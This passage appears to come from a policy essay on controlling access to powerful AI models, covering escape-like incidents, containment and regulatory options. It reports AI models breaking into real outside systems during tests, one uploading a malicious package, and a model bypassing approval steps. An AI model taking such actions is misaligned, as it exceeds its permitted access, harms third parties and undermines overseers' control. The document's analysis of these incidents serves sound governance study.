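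Events earlier in the year support that view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case Mythos 5, which Anthropic was withholding from the public at the time, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

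Other companies had the same problem. OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face, and CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases.

Human error played a large part in Anthropic's four cases, so they are weak evidence that a model would try to escape. But they are strong evidence that withholding a model, which limits who can use it, is different from containing it, which limits what it can reach. Vetting customers doesn't prevent accidents in the developer's own tests, and the most dangerous tests often happen before anyone has decided whether to release the model.

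Rules for dangerous pathogens now cover both who may hold them and how to contain them. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. The public had no access to the virus, and the disease had already stopped spreading naturally. Governments later moved the known stocks to two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, which the World Health Organization inspects.

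Better training may reduce the risk. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task. Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approval steps, and Anthropic said it had tested fewer impossible tasks than it would like.

### Regulators without public authority

Rostoum wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. Governments had begun to use advanced AI before they had rules for it. She did not accuse Anthropic of seizing power, and she thought the companies might not want the authority, but "someone has to exercise it".

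There is a good case for letting the company decide who gets access. It learns of a dangerous ability first, can act before a legislature meets, and can correct a filter within days. A business also doesn't normally need permission to refuse a sale. The US government's record in 2026 doesn't suggest that officials would have chosen better. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more defenders access in the spring, and the June order cut off foreign defenders along with foreign spies.

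A business's right to refuse customers is a weaker argument when only one or two companies have the product and a hospital or utility they turn away has to face attackers without it. A public regulator that turns someone down normally has to follow published rules and answer to a court. AI companies have published criteria, but they wrote the criteria themselves and can change them.

Private control also depends on every developer being careful. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos responsible but voluntary, and warned that little would compel the next company to do the same. It cited an allegation that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk and then released it without some safeguards that critics thought the rating required.

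ARI wants independent reviewers to assess a *safety case* before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already have to make such arguments. A safety case forces a developer to state its assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them. The requirement would apply to releasing Mythos to 50 firms as well as to a public release, and it could cover internal use if the rules required a safety case before testing began. ARI accepts that safety cases would not address capabilities that spread through published research.

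Shevlane suggested in 2022 that developers could let a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses to permit, and that governments might eventually prohibit some uses. In a third arrangement, used in the thalidomide programme, the company runs the controls and a public agency sets the conditions. Anthropic's joint review of applicants with the US government is a step towards this arrangement. But a neutral agency may be difficult to find, because US intelligence agencies want to use Mythos themselves, whereas the Food and Drug Administration had no use for thalidomide.
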